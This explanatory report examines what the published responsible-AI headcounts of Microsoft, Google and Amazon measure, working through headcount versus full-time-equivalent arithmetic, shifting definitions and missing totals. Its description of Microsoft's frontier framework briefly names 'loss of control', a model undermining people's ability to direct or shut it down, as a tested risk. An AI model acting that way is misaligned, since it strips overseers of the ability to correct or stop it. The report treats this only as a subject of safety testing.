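# What the responsible-AI headcounts of Microsoft, Google and Amazon count

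## Background: responsible AI, frontier model risk and ways of counting staff

Responsible AI is the name that large technology companies give to their work to make AI systems meet stated principles, such as fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. Some of these companies publish how many people do this work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), for example, put the company's "responsible AI community" at over 400 people. That total covers people with very different jobs and doesn't show how many hours each of them spends on the work. Readers therefore can't tell from it how many of these people check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

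### What the terms cover

Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* defines responsible AI as the steps the company takes to make sure that its AI systems uphold its AI principles. There are six of these: transparency, accountability, fairness, inclusiveness, reliability and safety, and privacy and security. Researchers use the term just as broadly. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, call it an umbrella term for research and practices that aim at safe, reliable and ethical AI. (Four of the five work at Google.)

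In an ordinary responsible-AI job, a product engineer helps colleagues fill in the impact assessment that Microsoft requires when a team starts on a generative AI application. Microsoft calls such a helper a Responsible AI Champion. Its "responsible AI community" is everyone it counts as working on responsible AI, full time or not, and its members work in policy, engineering, research and sales.

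Trust and safety is the function that writes and enforces rules against abuse of a company's products. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)'s *What We Do* describes members' work as deciding what content and behaviour is acceptable online and enforcing those decisions. In a typical job, an analyst reviews posts that users have reported and removes those that break the rules. Kelley and colleagues note that many trust and safety roles resemble responsible-AI jobs, and job titles do little to separate them, since the typical roles in TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* include software engineer, data scientist and product manager. A company could count an engineer who stops an image generator from producing sexual images of children as either trust and safety or responsible-AI staff.

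AI ethics and fairness deals with harm to people who use AI systems or are judged by them. A data scientist in this field might check whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. AI security protects AI systems from deliberate attack. An engineer in this field might protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent, assigning unintended failures to safety and the actions of adversaries to security. But the paper notes that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter, so even specialists would classify a terrorist's use of a chatbot differently.

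Frontier model risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, and what it does if a model has them, is a frontier safety framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks five capabilities:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks
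- advanced autonomy, meaning expert-level work without a human, AI research included
- loss of control, where a model undermines people's ability to direct it or shut it down
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour at scale

Microsoft tests its most advanced models in two stages. It first runs them through benchmarks of general ability, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, because high scores can be an early sign of dangerous capabilities. A model that shows frontier capabilities then goes through a deeper assessment. Testers attack it, fine-tune it and connect it to tools to find out the most it can do, and the company rates each capability low, medium, high or critical. A model is rated "high" for weapons if, for example, it gives someone with a science or engineering education meaningful help in making and delivering a known threat. Microsoft allows release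 only after reducing the risk to medium or low. A biologist who writes the weapons questions and judges whether the answers would help an attacker clearly has a frontier-risk job. Microsoft is still researching how to test for loss of control and manipulation, and has not yet set thresholds for them.

These fields overlap in practice. A red team attacks or misuses a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 as part of its security practice and later widened the team's work to other failures, such as output that repeats stereotypes, so a tester there can work on both security and fairness. An engineer who protects model weights also works in both security and frontier risk, since Microsoft calls the security of frontier models the first priority of its frontier framework.

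Published research rarely connects fairness with frontier risk. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and sorted them by how much each engaged with the other field. About 95 per cent did not engage with it in substance. Only 59 papers both took up the other field's arguments and tied the two sets of problems together. The fields do share some concerns, including opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance. The study covers papers rather than staff, and a language model did most of the sorting, though the two researchers checked the rare cases themselves. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that an expert in fair lending can also test whether a model gives help with nerve agents, or that a company with many fairness experts has any who work on frontier risk.

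### Four choices behind a total

A responsible-AI headcount depends on who is included. A company can count only a central office, or it can add the champions in product groups, the lawyers, the trust and safety analysts and the security engineers. The word used for the group also matters. Gizmodo reported Microsoft's figure as the size of its responsible AI "team", which, unlike "community", suggests a single department of people whose main job is responsible AI.

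Staff counts also differ in how they treat working time. A headcount is the number of people in a group, each counted once however little of their time the work takes. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is a unit of working time, and a group's FTE total is the number of full-time posts that would supply the same hours. Statistics Poland's *Full-time equivalents (FTE)* counts a full-time employee who spends half the year's working hours on research and development as 0.5 FTE, and a half-time employee who spends half of theirs as 0.25, with a maximum of one FTE per person.

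"Full time" can describe either a person's employment contract or their work on responsible AI. Someone with a full-time contract may spend one afternoon a month on responsible AI. Microsoft has usefully distinguished between people who work on responsible AI full time and people for whom it is a "core part" of the job, but "core part" does not specify a number of hours.

The date of the count also changes the result. A company that hires all autumn gets a bigger number by counting on 31 December than by averaging over the year. A company that counts in June and closes a team in July may keep reporting a number that includes people who have left. GRI (2021), which sets standards for sustainability reports, requires companies to state whether their employee numbers are in heads or FTE, and whether they describe the end of the period or an average across it.

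The last choice is whether to count contractors. GRI (2016) points companies to separate disclosures for employees and other workers. Including contractors could make a large difference to a responsible-AI headcount, since some platforms hand content moderation to outside vendors. The choice affects frontier work, too. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company worked over the previous year with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Their experts help to assess Microsoft's technology, but a count of Microsoft's employees would exclude them. GRI's rules apply to a company's whole workforce, not to individual programmes, so a company can follow them fully and still publish a responsible-AI total without explaining any of these choices.

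An invented company shows how much the choices matter. It has 100 people who do some responsible-AI work:

| Group | People | Time on responsible AI | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees in a central office | 20 | All of it | 20 |
| Employees in product groups | 40 | One day in five | 8 |
| Contractors who rate a model's answers | 40 | All of it | 40 |

The company can truthfully report 100 people if it counts everybody, 60 if it counts only employees, or 28 if it converts its employees' time into FTE. If three people in the central office test new models for dangerous capabilities, they make up 3 per cent of the largest total and almost 11 per cent of the smallest. Growth also depends on the counting method. If the company names another 20 product employees as one-day-a-week helpers, its employee headcount rises by a third and its FTE count by only a seventh, while the number of people testing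 for dangerous capabilities stays at three.

### What AI business each company is in

How many frontier testers a company needs depends partly on what it builds and sells. Microsoft trains its own models, including the general-purpose MAI-Thinking-1 and the image generator MAI-Image-2. It also offers models from partners and other developers through its Foundry platform, and puts AI into products such as Bing and the Copilot assistants. Google trains the Gemini models, builds them into its search engine and other consumer products, and sells them alongside other developers' models through its cloud. Amazon trains its own models, sells access to models from Anthropic and other developers through its cloud, and runs the voice assistant Alexa.

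A company that trains a frontier model needs people to test it for dangerous capabilities, while a company that sells a partner's model can rely on the partner's testers. In a list of voluntary commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised to refer customers who used OpenAI's models to the red-team results that OpenAI made available. Microsoft's headcount would not include the people who produced those results, because they were OpenAI's responsibility.

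Cloud customers create different work for responsible-AI staff. Between July 2025 and June 2026 Microsoft's reviewers received more than 450 "sensitive use" cases, where a system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. Nearly 30 per cent of the cases were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. Consumer chatbots need staff who think about teenagers, self-harm and emotional dependence. A small frontier team might therefore mean that a company neglects the risk or that it mostly sells models somebody else has tested, and readers can't tell which from the headcount alone.

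### Why companies publish such figures

Much of the reporting grew out of voluntary promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and four other AI companies agreed to commitments with the White House. According to a summary by CDIA, a trade association for consumer-data companies, these included "transparency reports" on what AI systems can and cannot do and where their use is appropriate. The reports were not about the companies' staff.

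In *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), Microsoft endorsed all the White House commitments and added several of its own, including an annual public report on how it manages AI. It argued that such reports drive corporate accountability and help the public follow progress, and that if other companies adopted them, they would record how practice matures across the industry. Microsoft promised to describe how its governance systems work and to provide case studies, but it did not promise a staff figure. The reports are voluntary, and so is any staff figure in them, which Microsoft can define differently the next year or leave out.

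Companies also have commercial reasons to publish these figures. Customers want reassurance before they build on a company's AI, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says that organisations increasingly have to show that they apply responsible-AI practices consistently. A staff figure can also answer critics. In the post that separated its full-time staff from the rest, Microsoft also defended its closure of a team called Ethics & Society, which had drawn a good deal of attention, and the number seems to be partly a reply to critics. These motives don't make the figures false, but they give a company a reason to prefer a wider count when several are available.

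Four kinds of evidence can help show who these people are. Company statements give the totals, using the company's own definitions. Organisational documents, such as descriptions of governance bodies and frontier frameworks, give more detail on duties than on numbers. Journalists and former employees sometimes give the size of a named team, which is more precise but covers only one part of the company. Outside researchers can try to count or estimate the frontier share directly, but without the staff list they must rely on public information.

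## Company statements: Microsoft's published totals from 2023 to 2026

Microsoft reported nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023 and over 400 in May 2024. Its 2026 report contains no total. With both totals, Microsoft published some information about how many of these people did the work full time. This information is enough to estimate how much working time the totals represent, and it also shows a change in the community that Microsoft didn't mention.

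### Nearly 350 people in May 2023

The 2023 figure comes from a blog post of 1 May by Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. It was part of her answer to questions people had often asked her at a summit on generative AI the week before, about how Microsoft does responsible AI and how well prepared it was. Microsoft had "nearly 350 people working on responsible AI", she wrote, and "just over a third" of them, 129, were "dedicated to it full time". The rest had responsible-AI duties "as a core part of their jobs".

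If "nearly 350" means at most 350, the remainder was about 221 people, and full-timers made up 37 per cent of the total. This is the more informative of the two counts because it gives an exact number for the full-time staff and a rough description of everyone else. Crampton also wrote that the number had grown since Microsoft started this work in 2017, but she gave no earlier figure, so the rate of growth before 2023 is unknown.

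She promised further investment in hiring new people, assigning more people to responsible AI full time, and training more employees across the company. She wrote that Microsoft's leaders had committed to this and that she would share more in the coming months, but she set no target. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its Responsible AI Program* (2023) noted that Microsoft hadn't said when it would do the hiring, and that "just 129" of the people worked on responsible AI full time.

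A new hire adds one person to both Microsoft's payroll and its responsible-AI community. Moving an existing member from part-time to full-time work adds working time but doesn't change the headcount. Training an employee from outside the community could raise the headcount by one without any hiring, if Microsoft then counts that employee as a member.

### Over 400 people in May 2024

Microsoft published its first annual transparency report on responsible AI a year later, on 1 May 2024. In the key takeaways, Microsoft wrote that it had grown its responsible AI community "from 350 members to over 400 members" in the second half of 2023, an increase of 16.6 per cent. Later in the report, it repeated the total and added that more than half of these people worked on responsible AI full time. It also had over 140 Responsible AI Champions, more than 50 of whom had joined the programme in 2023.

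| | Post of May 2023 | Report of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | "nearly 350" | "over 400" |
| Full time on responsible AI | 129 | "more than half" |
| Description of the others | Responsible AI is "a core part of their jobs" | None |
| Champions | "a large network" | "over 140" |

The 2024 total probably describes the end of 2023, since Microsoft measured the growth over the second half of that year. The starting point of 350 matches the May figure, which was "nearly 350". Either the community didn't grow in May and June, or Microsoft reused a rounded number from May, in which case the increase took eight months rather than six.

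Microsoft attributed the growth to adding Champions in its engineering groups and increasing "the number of full-time employees" who work on central responsible-AI infrastructure, red teaming and checks on whether products are ready to launch. Here "full-time" could refer to employees' contracts, but in the "more than half" figure it almost certainly means working full-time on responsible AI, because otherwise nearly half of the community would have had part-time contracts.

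### Why the part-time group must have shrunk

An increase of 16.6 per cent on 350 people gives about 408, or 58 more than before. More than half of these, over 204 people, worked full-time, up from 129. Because the full-time group grew by more than 75 while the whole community grew by only 58, the part-time group must have shrunk by more than 17, from about 221 to fewer than 204.

Rounding doesn't explain the fall in the number of part-timers. If the total was 401, the smallest number that is "over 400", at least 201 people were full time and at most 200 were part time. For the part-time group to have stayed at 221, there would have to have been at least 222 full-timers, and so at least 443 people in all. Microsoft would hardly have described 443 people as "over 400", and the total would have grown by about 27 per cent.

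The full-time group grew by more than 58 per cent, a much better result for Microsoft than the 16.6 per cent in its key takeaways. Microsoft didn't publish this comparison or explain why the number of part-time members fell. There are at least three possible explanations.

One possibility is that existing members were reassigned from part-time to full-time work. If nobody left the community, the number who switched ranges from about 17, if all 58 newcomers started full time, to about 75, if all of them were part time. If the newcomers had the same mix as the community of May 2023, about 21 of them were full time and about 54 existing members switched. Any of these numbers would fit Crampton's plan to assign more people to the work full time.

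Turnover could have had the same effect. Part-time members may have left Microsoft, or kept their jobs and dropped their responsible-AI duties, while the company filled new full-time posts. In that case, more than 58 people joined. If 40 part-timers left, for example, 98 people joined to produce the net increase of 58.

Microsoft may also have changed its definitions. It described the people working full time on responsible AI as "dedicated to" it in 2023 and as people who "focus on" it in 2024. An engineer who spends four days a week on the work could count as part time under a strict reading of the first phrase and full time under a loose reading of the second. The 2024 account of the community also no longer describes the others as people with responsible AI as a core part of their jobs, so the threshold for membership may have changed too.

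Reassignment has the most support, though the evidence is limited. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the additional members included both new hires and existing employees. People Matters' *Microsoft goes all-in on responsible AI, team now exceeds 400 people* also mentioned new hires and "the reassignment of existing personnel". Neither outlet reported how many people were in each group. Both also described people who joined the community, which doesn't show how many existing members went from part-time to full-time work.

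The Champions make the fall harder to explain. Microsoft counts them as members of the community, since it writes that they train "other members" of it. More than 50 Champions joined the programme in 2023. If they had all entered the part-time group after the May count, more than 67 other people would have had to leave that group for it to shrink by more than 17. It seems more likely that some had joined before May, that some do the job full time, or that some were already in the community when they became Champions and so added no one to the total.

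### From people to working time

A simple formula converts these counts into full-time equivalents (FTE). If F is the number of full-timers, P is the number of part-timers and p is the average share of their working time that the part-timers give to responsible AI, then

FTE = F + pP

This assumes that everyone has a full-time contract. For the 2024 report, F and P are both about 204. If the part-timers give a tenth of their time, or half a day a week, the community supplies about 224 FTE (204 + 0.1 × 204). If they give half their time, it supplies about 306. The same calculation for May 2023 uses 129 full-timers and 221 part-timers.

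| Share of time given by part-timers (p) | FTE, May 2023 | FTE, 2024 report | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 151 | 224 | 49% |
| 0.25 | 184 | 255 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 240 | 306 | 28% |
| 0.75 | 295 | 357 | 21% |

Working time grew faster than the headcount in every row because the community gained full-timers and lost part-timers. A headcount can therefore overstate a group's size and understate its growth. The 2024 figures are minimums for each value of p, since "more than half" could mean more than 204 full-timers. If 60 per cent of the community worked full time, the total would be about 261 FTE at p = 0.1 and 326 at p = 0.5.

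But the growth rates hold only if p was the same in both years, and Microsoft has published nothing that shows whether it was. Suppose part-timers spent half their time on responsible AI in 2023, when it was a "core part" of their jobs, and only a tenth in 2024, after Microsoft had brought in new members with lighter duties. Working time would then have fallen from about 240 FTE to about 224, while the headcount rose by 16.6 per cent. The published figures are compatible with such a sharp drop in p, although it is unlikely given the emphasis on full-time work in 2023.

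The value of p depends heavily on the Champions. If all 140 or so were part time, they made up more than two-thirds of the part-time group, and Microsoft hasn't said how many hours the role takes. If Champions spent half a day a week on responsible AI and the other 64 part-timers spent half their time on it, the community would supply about 250 FTE (204 + 14 + 32).

The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a short analysis by an advocacy group, assumed 300 full-time equivalents to estimate that at most 4 per cent of Microsoft's AI workforce worked on responsibility. With 204 full-time and 204 part-time staff, that total implies that the part-timers spend about 47 per cent of their time on responsible AI. This is plausible if responsible AI was a core part of their jobs, but probably too high if most of them were Champions with another main job.

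Microsoft didn't break down either total by subject, so neither statement includes a figure for staff who work on frontier model risk. Of the areas where it reported adding full-time employees, red teaming is the most clearly connected to that risk, but Microsoft's AI Red Team also tests for ordinary security flaws and for stereotypes. Microsoft was also building up outside red teams to test the most capable models in sensitive areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and a count of employees leaves those teams out.

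### How the "community" became a "team"

Microsoft has been fairly clear that these people don't form a single department, though much of the press reported them as a team. Crampton wrote in 2023 that one team or one discipline for responsible AI would not have met the company's objectives, and that Microsoft had instead spread the work across its business groups. Microsoft made the same argument in its 2024 report, in the chapter that gives the staff figure.

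Coverage of the 2023 count stayed fairly close to the original. Redmond Channel Partner repeated the number of full-time staff. Neowin's *Microsoft goes into more detail on how it plans to regulate responsible AI products* described 350 people as working "in some capacity" on responsible AI, which indicates that the amount of work varies. That description is weaker than Microsoft's, though, because it could include someone who attends one meeting a month, which would hardly be a core part of the job.

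The wording changed further in 2024, when several publications called the group a team. Bloomberg Law used "team" and "personnel" in its headline and opened with the expansion of "the team responsible for ensuring its artificial intelligence products are safe". It reported in the next paragraph that only somewhat more than half of the group worked on this full time, but many people read only the headline. Nguyen (2024) wrote in Quartz that Microsoft "grew its responsible AI team from 350 to over 400 people". McKay's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report* also described a team growing from 350 to 400 personnel. Even the Center for AI Policy called it a team, in an article that questioned what the numbers meant.

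People Matters, a human-resources news site, departed furthest from Microsoft's wording. It described a "dedicated responsible AI workforce" of more than 400 employees and "over 400 specialists in ethical AI", although the same article quoted Microsoft's sentence about its "community". By Microsoft's figures, up to about 203 of these people did not work on responsible AI full time, and some members held jobs in sales. AI Business' *Microsoft Highlights Responsible AI Efforts in New Report* kept Microsoft's term, describing a "responsible AI community" with more than 400 members.

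The choice of word could lead a reader to take 408 people for 408 full-time specialists. That would overestimate the working time by a third if the part-timers spend half their time on responsible AI, and by about four-fifths if they spend a tenth. A reader who pictures the community as a single department could also expect much of it to be available to test a new model before release, although many of its members have other products to build or sell.

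The wording also affects comparisons between companies. Bloomberg Law mentioned Microsoft's growth alongside layoffs that had "gutted trust and safety teams" at Meta and Google. Layoffs reduce a company's payroll, but Microsoft's 58 extra members included some people it already employed, so it added fewer than 58 new jobs unless it was also replacing members who had left. Trust and safety is also a different function, and a company could cut it heavily while its responsible-AI community grew. The two sets of figures can't show which company had more people keeping its products safe.

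### The reports of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives no headcount in its key takeaways, where the 16.6 per cent had appeared a year earlier, or in its governance chapter. The governance chapter does explain the community's structure in more detail, distinguishing a Responsible AI Governance Community, which includes the Champions and the leaders responsible for each division, from the wider responsible AI community, which also includes engineers, researchers and the AI Red Team. Microsoft wrote that the Governance Community had "grown to include" accountable vice presidents, division leads and lead Champions. This describes growth in the kinds of role and doesn't show whether the number of people rose or fell.

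The 2026 report gives no total for the Governance Community, no number of Champions and no full-time share. Microsoft doesn't explain the omission. It says it is committed to strengthening the community "where needed" and has invested more in the members who build custom systems for customers, but gives no staff numbers for either. The report gives figures for activity instead: nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, more than 100 red-team operations in 2025, and a 99 per cent completion rate for the company's ethics training, which covers responsible AI. It also says that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to rewrite the company's internal rules, but that figure only counts people consulted on one project.

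Activity figures show that the workload has grown, but they are a poor guide to staffing. Microsoft's experts received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, a little over half as many as in the year to June 2026, and the AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024. If 408 people had handled the 1,300 cases and the number of cases per person had stayed the same, 2,500 cases would have needed about 785 people. But Microsoft has since changed the process. Employees now answer a few factual questions about their product, and software directs them to the requirements that apply, so the same number of experts can handle more cases. The number of reviews is therefore consistent with a community that has doubled since 2024, stayed the same size or shrunk.

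The training figure is even less useful. It covers all of Microsoft's employees, nearly all of whom have no special responsible-AI role. It was 99 per cent at the end of 2023 and again in January 2025, so it had almost no room to rise if Microsoft increased its effort. It would also stay the same if Microsoft halved the community.

Microsoft may have stopped publishing a total because, as it adds responsible-AI duties to more jobs, the community becomes harder to define and a single number means less. The total may also have stopped growing, which would make it less attractive to publish. No public evidence favours either explanation. The "over 400" in the 2024 report describes the community at about the end of 2023, so the figure is almost three years old by December 2026.

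## Company statements: what Google and Amazon have said about their numbers

Google's best-known figure for its responsible-AI staff is a target rather than a count. In May 2021, a Google vice president said her team would grow to 200 researchers but gave no date. Google declined to report on progress a year later, and its responsibility reports of 2025 and 2026 contain no staff total. Amazon doesn't appear to have published a responsible-AI headcount. Both companies publish numbers of papers, tools, tests and training hours, and readers could mistake some of these for staff figures.

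### Google's promise of 200 researchers

*Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Kanebridge News, reports that Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, promised at a Journal festival on 11 May 2021 that new hires would bring the responsible AI team she led to 200 researchers. The article called this a doubling, so the team had about 100 people at the time. Croak also said that Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, had committed to a bigger operating budget for a team that checks code and products for discrimination and other harms.

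The announcement followed the loss of both leaders of Google's ethical AI team. Timnit Gebru, who left in 2020, says that Google fired her because of studies critical of its approach to AI. Google then dismissed Margaret Mitchell for allegedly sharing internal documents outside the company. Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* linked both departures to a conflict over a paper on the dangers of large language models, an account that Google disputes. In the following months, staff resigned, job candidates turned down interviews and a leading AI ethics conference suspended Google's sponsorship. Google therefore had a strong reason to announce that the group would grow.

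The departures also make the promise harder to interpret, because if Google measured the doubling from the team's size in May 2021, some of the new hires would have replaced people who had just left. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute and an organiser of the 2018 walkouts at Google, told Tech Brew that the company was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated".

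Google said only that the growth would happen "in the coming years". If Croak's team started with 100 people and grew at a steady rate, it would have had about 141 members after a year if it were to double in two years, and about 107 if it were to double in ten. Either pace would have kept the promise, so nobody outside Google could tell after a year or two whether the company was behind.

The target also applied to a fairly narrow group. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light on details* (2022), Tulsee Doshi, the head of product in Croak's organisation, said it covered researchers working on the social and technical questions of responsible AI. She said it excluded product, legal and policy teams with related duties, as well as researchers working on fairness in specific fields such as image analysis. If Google had counted its staff as broadly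 as Microsoft did in 2023, it would have started from more than 100.

Those boundaries also moved. In 2021 Google said it had brought together 10 teams under Croak, but a year later Doshi said the organisation had started as five or six. They may have counted sub-teams differently. Doshi also said Google had moved its accessibility team out of the ethical AI department and into its "core" business. Such moves change a unit's size even if nobody joins or leaves the company. Moving a team of 20 into a unit of 100, for example, would take the unit a fifth of the way to doubling. Croak spoke of hires, but Google didn't say whether transfers would count towards the 200.

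Croak's examples of the team's work were about fairness rather than frontier model risk. Health was to be one of the team's areas of focus, and she described an algorithm that detects abnormal heart rhythms when a user puts a finger on an Android phone. Her team helped to establish that the readings were more variable and less accurate for people with darker skin, which Google had to address before release. Google placed the team in its research organisation, but the company's most advanced models now come from a different part of it, Google DeepMind. Even a confirmed total of 200 would therefore be a poor guide to how many people at Google work on frontier risk.

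### What Google said when journalists asked

Tech Brew asked Google for details in the week of the announcement. A representative replied that the company had no more funding details to share and sent a list of its responsible-AI efforts. When the reporter asked whether Google was putting appearances ahead of changes to its business, the representative pointed to the earlier statement about the 10 teams. One member of the ethics team said she had not known about the plan.

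When Tech Brew asked again a year later, Google declined to give a timeline or any numbers for the change in staff and funding since the announcement. Croak said in a statement that Google was "continuing to grow our teams working on Responsible AI" and increasing its overall investment. Even a small increase in staff would fit that description. "Our teams" could also include groups outside her own organisation, so the statement doesn't show that the 200-person unit grew.

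Alex Hanna, a former senior research scientist on the ethical AI team, said of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." She could probably tell whether the organisation had doubled, but she had been on only one of its teams and left in February 2022, nine months after the announcement. She was also not neutral, since she had joined the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. Her account is good evidence that Google had not doubled the group by early 2022, but it doesn't show that Google broke its promise, because the company hadn't said how many years the doubling would take.

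Google's responsibility reports of 2025 and 2026 don't mention the target. Checking whether Google met it would be difficult after the reorganisations, because a fair test would need a list of the teams that made up the original 100, and Google has not published one.

Some staff doubted that more people would make much difference. Blake Lemoine, a senior engineer in Croak's division, told Tech Brew that Google's product organisations didn't have to get ethics reviews from it, so the division had to persuade them that its advice would improve their products. Lemoine still thought Google was "heading in the right direction", and he said that YouTube and Safe Search did ask for reviews. He had just gone on paid leave, which he said the company had imposed. If his description was right, doubling the number of researchers would have made more advice available but given them no new power to stop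 a launch.

### What Google's reports count instead

Google says it has published annual reports on AI responsibility since adopting its AI principles in 2018. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) has a page of headline results, including more than 300 research papers, $120 million for AI education and 19,000 "security professionals". The 19,000 are people who used a Google questionnaire that produces a list of the AI risks facing their own organisation, not Google employees.

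The other groups that Google counts in the report helped with individual projects. Google consulted more than 50 external experts about the biosecurity risks of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of molecules, and recruited 50 testers to keep diaries about the research assistant NotebookLM. The report also describes several groups of Google employees, including an AI Red Team for security, a Content Adversarial Red Team (CART) and the executives who review launches, but it doesn't give their sizes.

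The closest thing to a measure of effort in Google's *Progress Report* (2026) is the number of exercises the CART team completed, which was over 350 in 2025 alone. A year earlier, Google reported over 150 exercises without saying what period they covered. The 2025 figure is a bit more than twice the number for either 2024 alone or all the team's earlier years combined, depending on which period Google meant.

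Estimating staff from either number requires knowing how much work an exercise takes. Assuming a tester works 46 weeks a year, 350 exercises would need about 15 full-time testers if each took two people one week, and about 91 if each took four people three weeks. Google also uses automated attacks to support its human testers, so the number of exercises can rise faster than the number of people. The main subjects Google lists for CART are child safety and content safety, so probably only part of CART's work, if any, is about biological weapons or loss of control.

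Google also mentions a Novel AI Testing team, which it formed to run large-scale evaluations of advanced agents and other new systems, and of a feature that personalises answers with a user's own data. Google says the team evaluates its "most advanced frontier systems", but testing a frontier system is not always frontier-risk work. Checking whether a personalised assistant handles someone's medical history tactfully, for example, tests a very capable model for an everyday harm. Google does not give the team's size or a breakdown of its tests.

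Google defines AI responsibility very broadly, which would complicate any future headcount. Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* says that responsibility means both reducing risks and using AI to improve lives and address social and scientific challenges. The 2026 report accordingly has pages on flood forecasts, eye screening and a model that helps to interpret the human genome. Under this definition, Google could count a hydrologist who improves flood warnings as responsible-AI staff. Microsoft's definition is narrower, so the two companies' totals could include quite different kinds of staff under the same name.

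Google has also answered a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, about how it manages the risks of advanced AI. Companies all answer the same questionnaire, which is part of a reporting framework the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The questionnaire covers whether relevant staff receive training but not how many people work on risk, so the lack of a headcount in a company's answers isn't evidence that the company is hiding one.

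In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Google refers to its "world class teams of safety experts" when explaining how it tests models. It is more precise about the external groups that tested its Gemini 1.5 model, writing that some worked on the tests full time and others one or two days a week. This kind of information would make an employee headcount meaningful, and Google evidently had it for at least some of its external testers.

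Google again gave no total in August 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company would move an "AI responsibility" team from DeepMind to its lobbying and public policy division. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the team at roughly 90 people. Some members feared that the move would make their research less independent. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google responded that "many teams across Google" work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their work. Google's reply implies that the 90 are only part of the workforce in this area. A total would have supported its argument much better than "many teams", but the company may not have had one ready, or may not have wanted to defend a definition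 of who counts.

### How Amazon describes its staff

No headcount comparable to Microsoft's "over 400" turned up in Amazon's public pages on responsible AI or its answers to the OECD. On a page about generative AI at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon refers to "a team of dedicated responsible AI experts" who work alongside its engineering and development organisations. "Dedicated" suggests that they do this work full time. Microsoft used the same word in 2023, but added "full time" and gave the number, 129.

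Amazon gives its most detailed account in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published in November 2025. Amazon describes a central "Responsible AI Governance team" that coordinates with responsible-AI teams elsewhere in the company. These teams write requirements on fairness, privacy, safety and several other areas, and check how well the employees who build AI systems meet them. The report focuses on Nova, Amazon's own family of models, so it might not include a company-wide staff total even if Amazon kept one.

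Other pages identify some of the teams. Diya Wynn created the AWS responsible AI team in late 2020, according to *Reid Blackman*, an Amazon Science article about a writer on AI ethics. Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* profiles scientists from the company's responsible-AI and policy teams. One is a member of the "AGI RAI" (artificial general intelligence, responsible AI) team who works on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of data. So Amazon employs specialists in this field in more than one part of the company. But the teams may overlap or may have merged since 2020, and even a complete list of team names would not give a total headcount.

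A total would also depend on whom Amazon included. In *Our approach*, Amazon says it brings together experts from its security, privacy, science, engineering, public policy and legal teams. A count of everyone in those teams who sometimes advises on an AI product would probably be much larger than a count of the central governance team.

Several of the numbers that Amazon does publish refer to people outside the company, who don't belong in a headcount of its staff. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly funded a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that supported 70 faculty members at more than 40 institutions. Amazon has also funded 65 PhD fellowships through its university partnerships since 2021.

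Amazon also reports more than 70 responsible-AI tools and other offerings, more than 500 publications and "tens of thousands" of hours of employee training. The training figure counts time employees spent learning about responsible AI, not time spent working on it as their job. It also doesn't show how many employees were trained, since 20,000 hours could be 10,000 employees each taking a two-hour course or 500 employees each training for a 40-hour week.

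The number of publications is no better a guide to how many researchers Amazon employs. Amazon describes the 500 as published papers, studies and scientific blogs, while Amazon Science describes them as research papers that the company "funded or published". The fairness programme with the National Science Foundation produced 283 publications. If Amazon counts them, outside academics could have written more than half of the 500.

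Amazon's staff who fight fraud and abuse belong in a trust and safety count rather than a responsible-AI one. In its answers to the OECD, Amazon mentions AWS Trust & Safety and Fraud teams that detect and block abusive customers on its cloud. Someone on those teams might shut down an account for sending phishing emails and never deal with an AI model. The people who remove counterfeit goods from Amazon's shop also belong in the trust and safety count.

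Amazon has people working on frontier model risk but doesn't say how many. It tests its Nova models for three kinds of dangerous capability: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research. It says its red-team network includes employees and outsiders, some of whom specialise in these risks. For Nova Premier, one of the larger models in the family, the firm Nemesys Insights assessed the weapons risks and the evaluation organisation METR assessed the automation of AI research. An employee headcount would not include the staff of either organisation.

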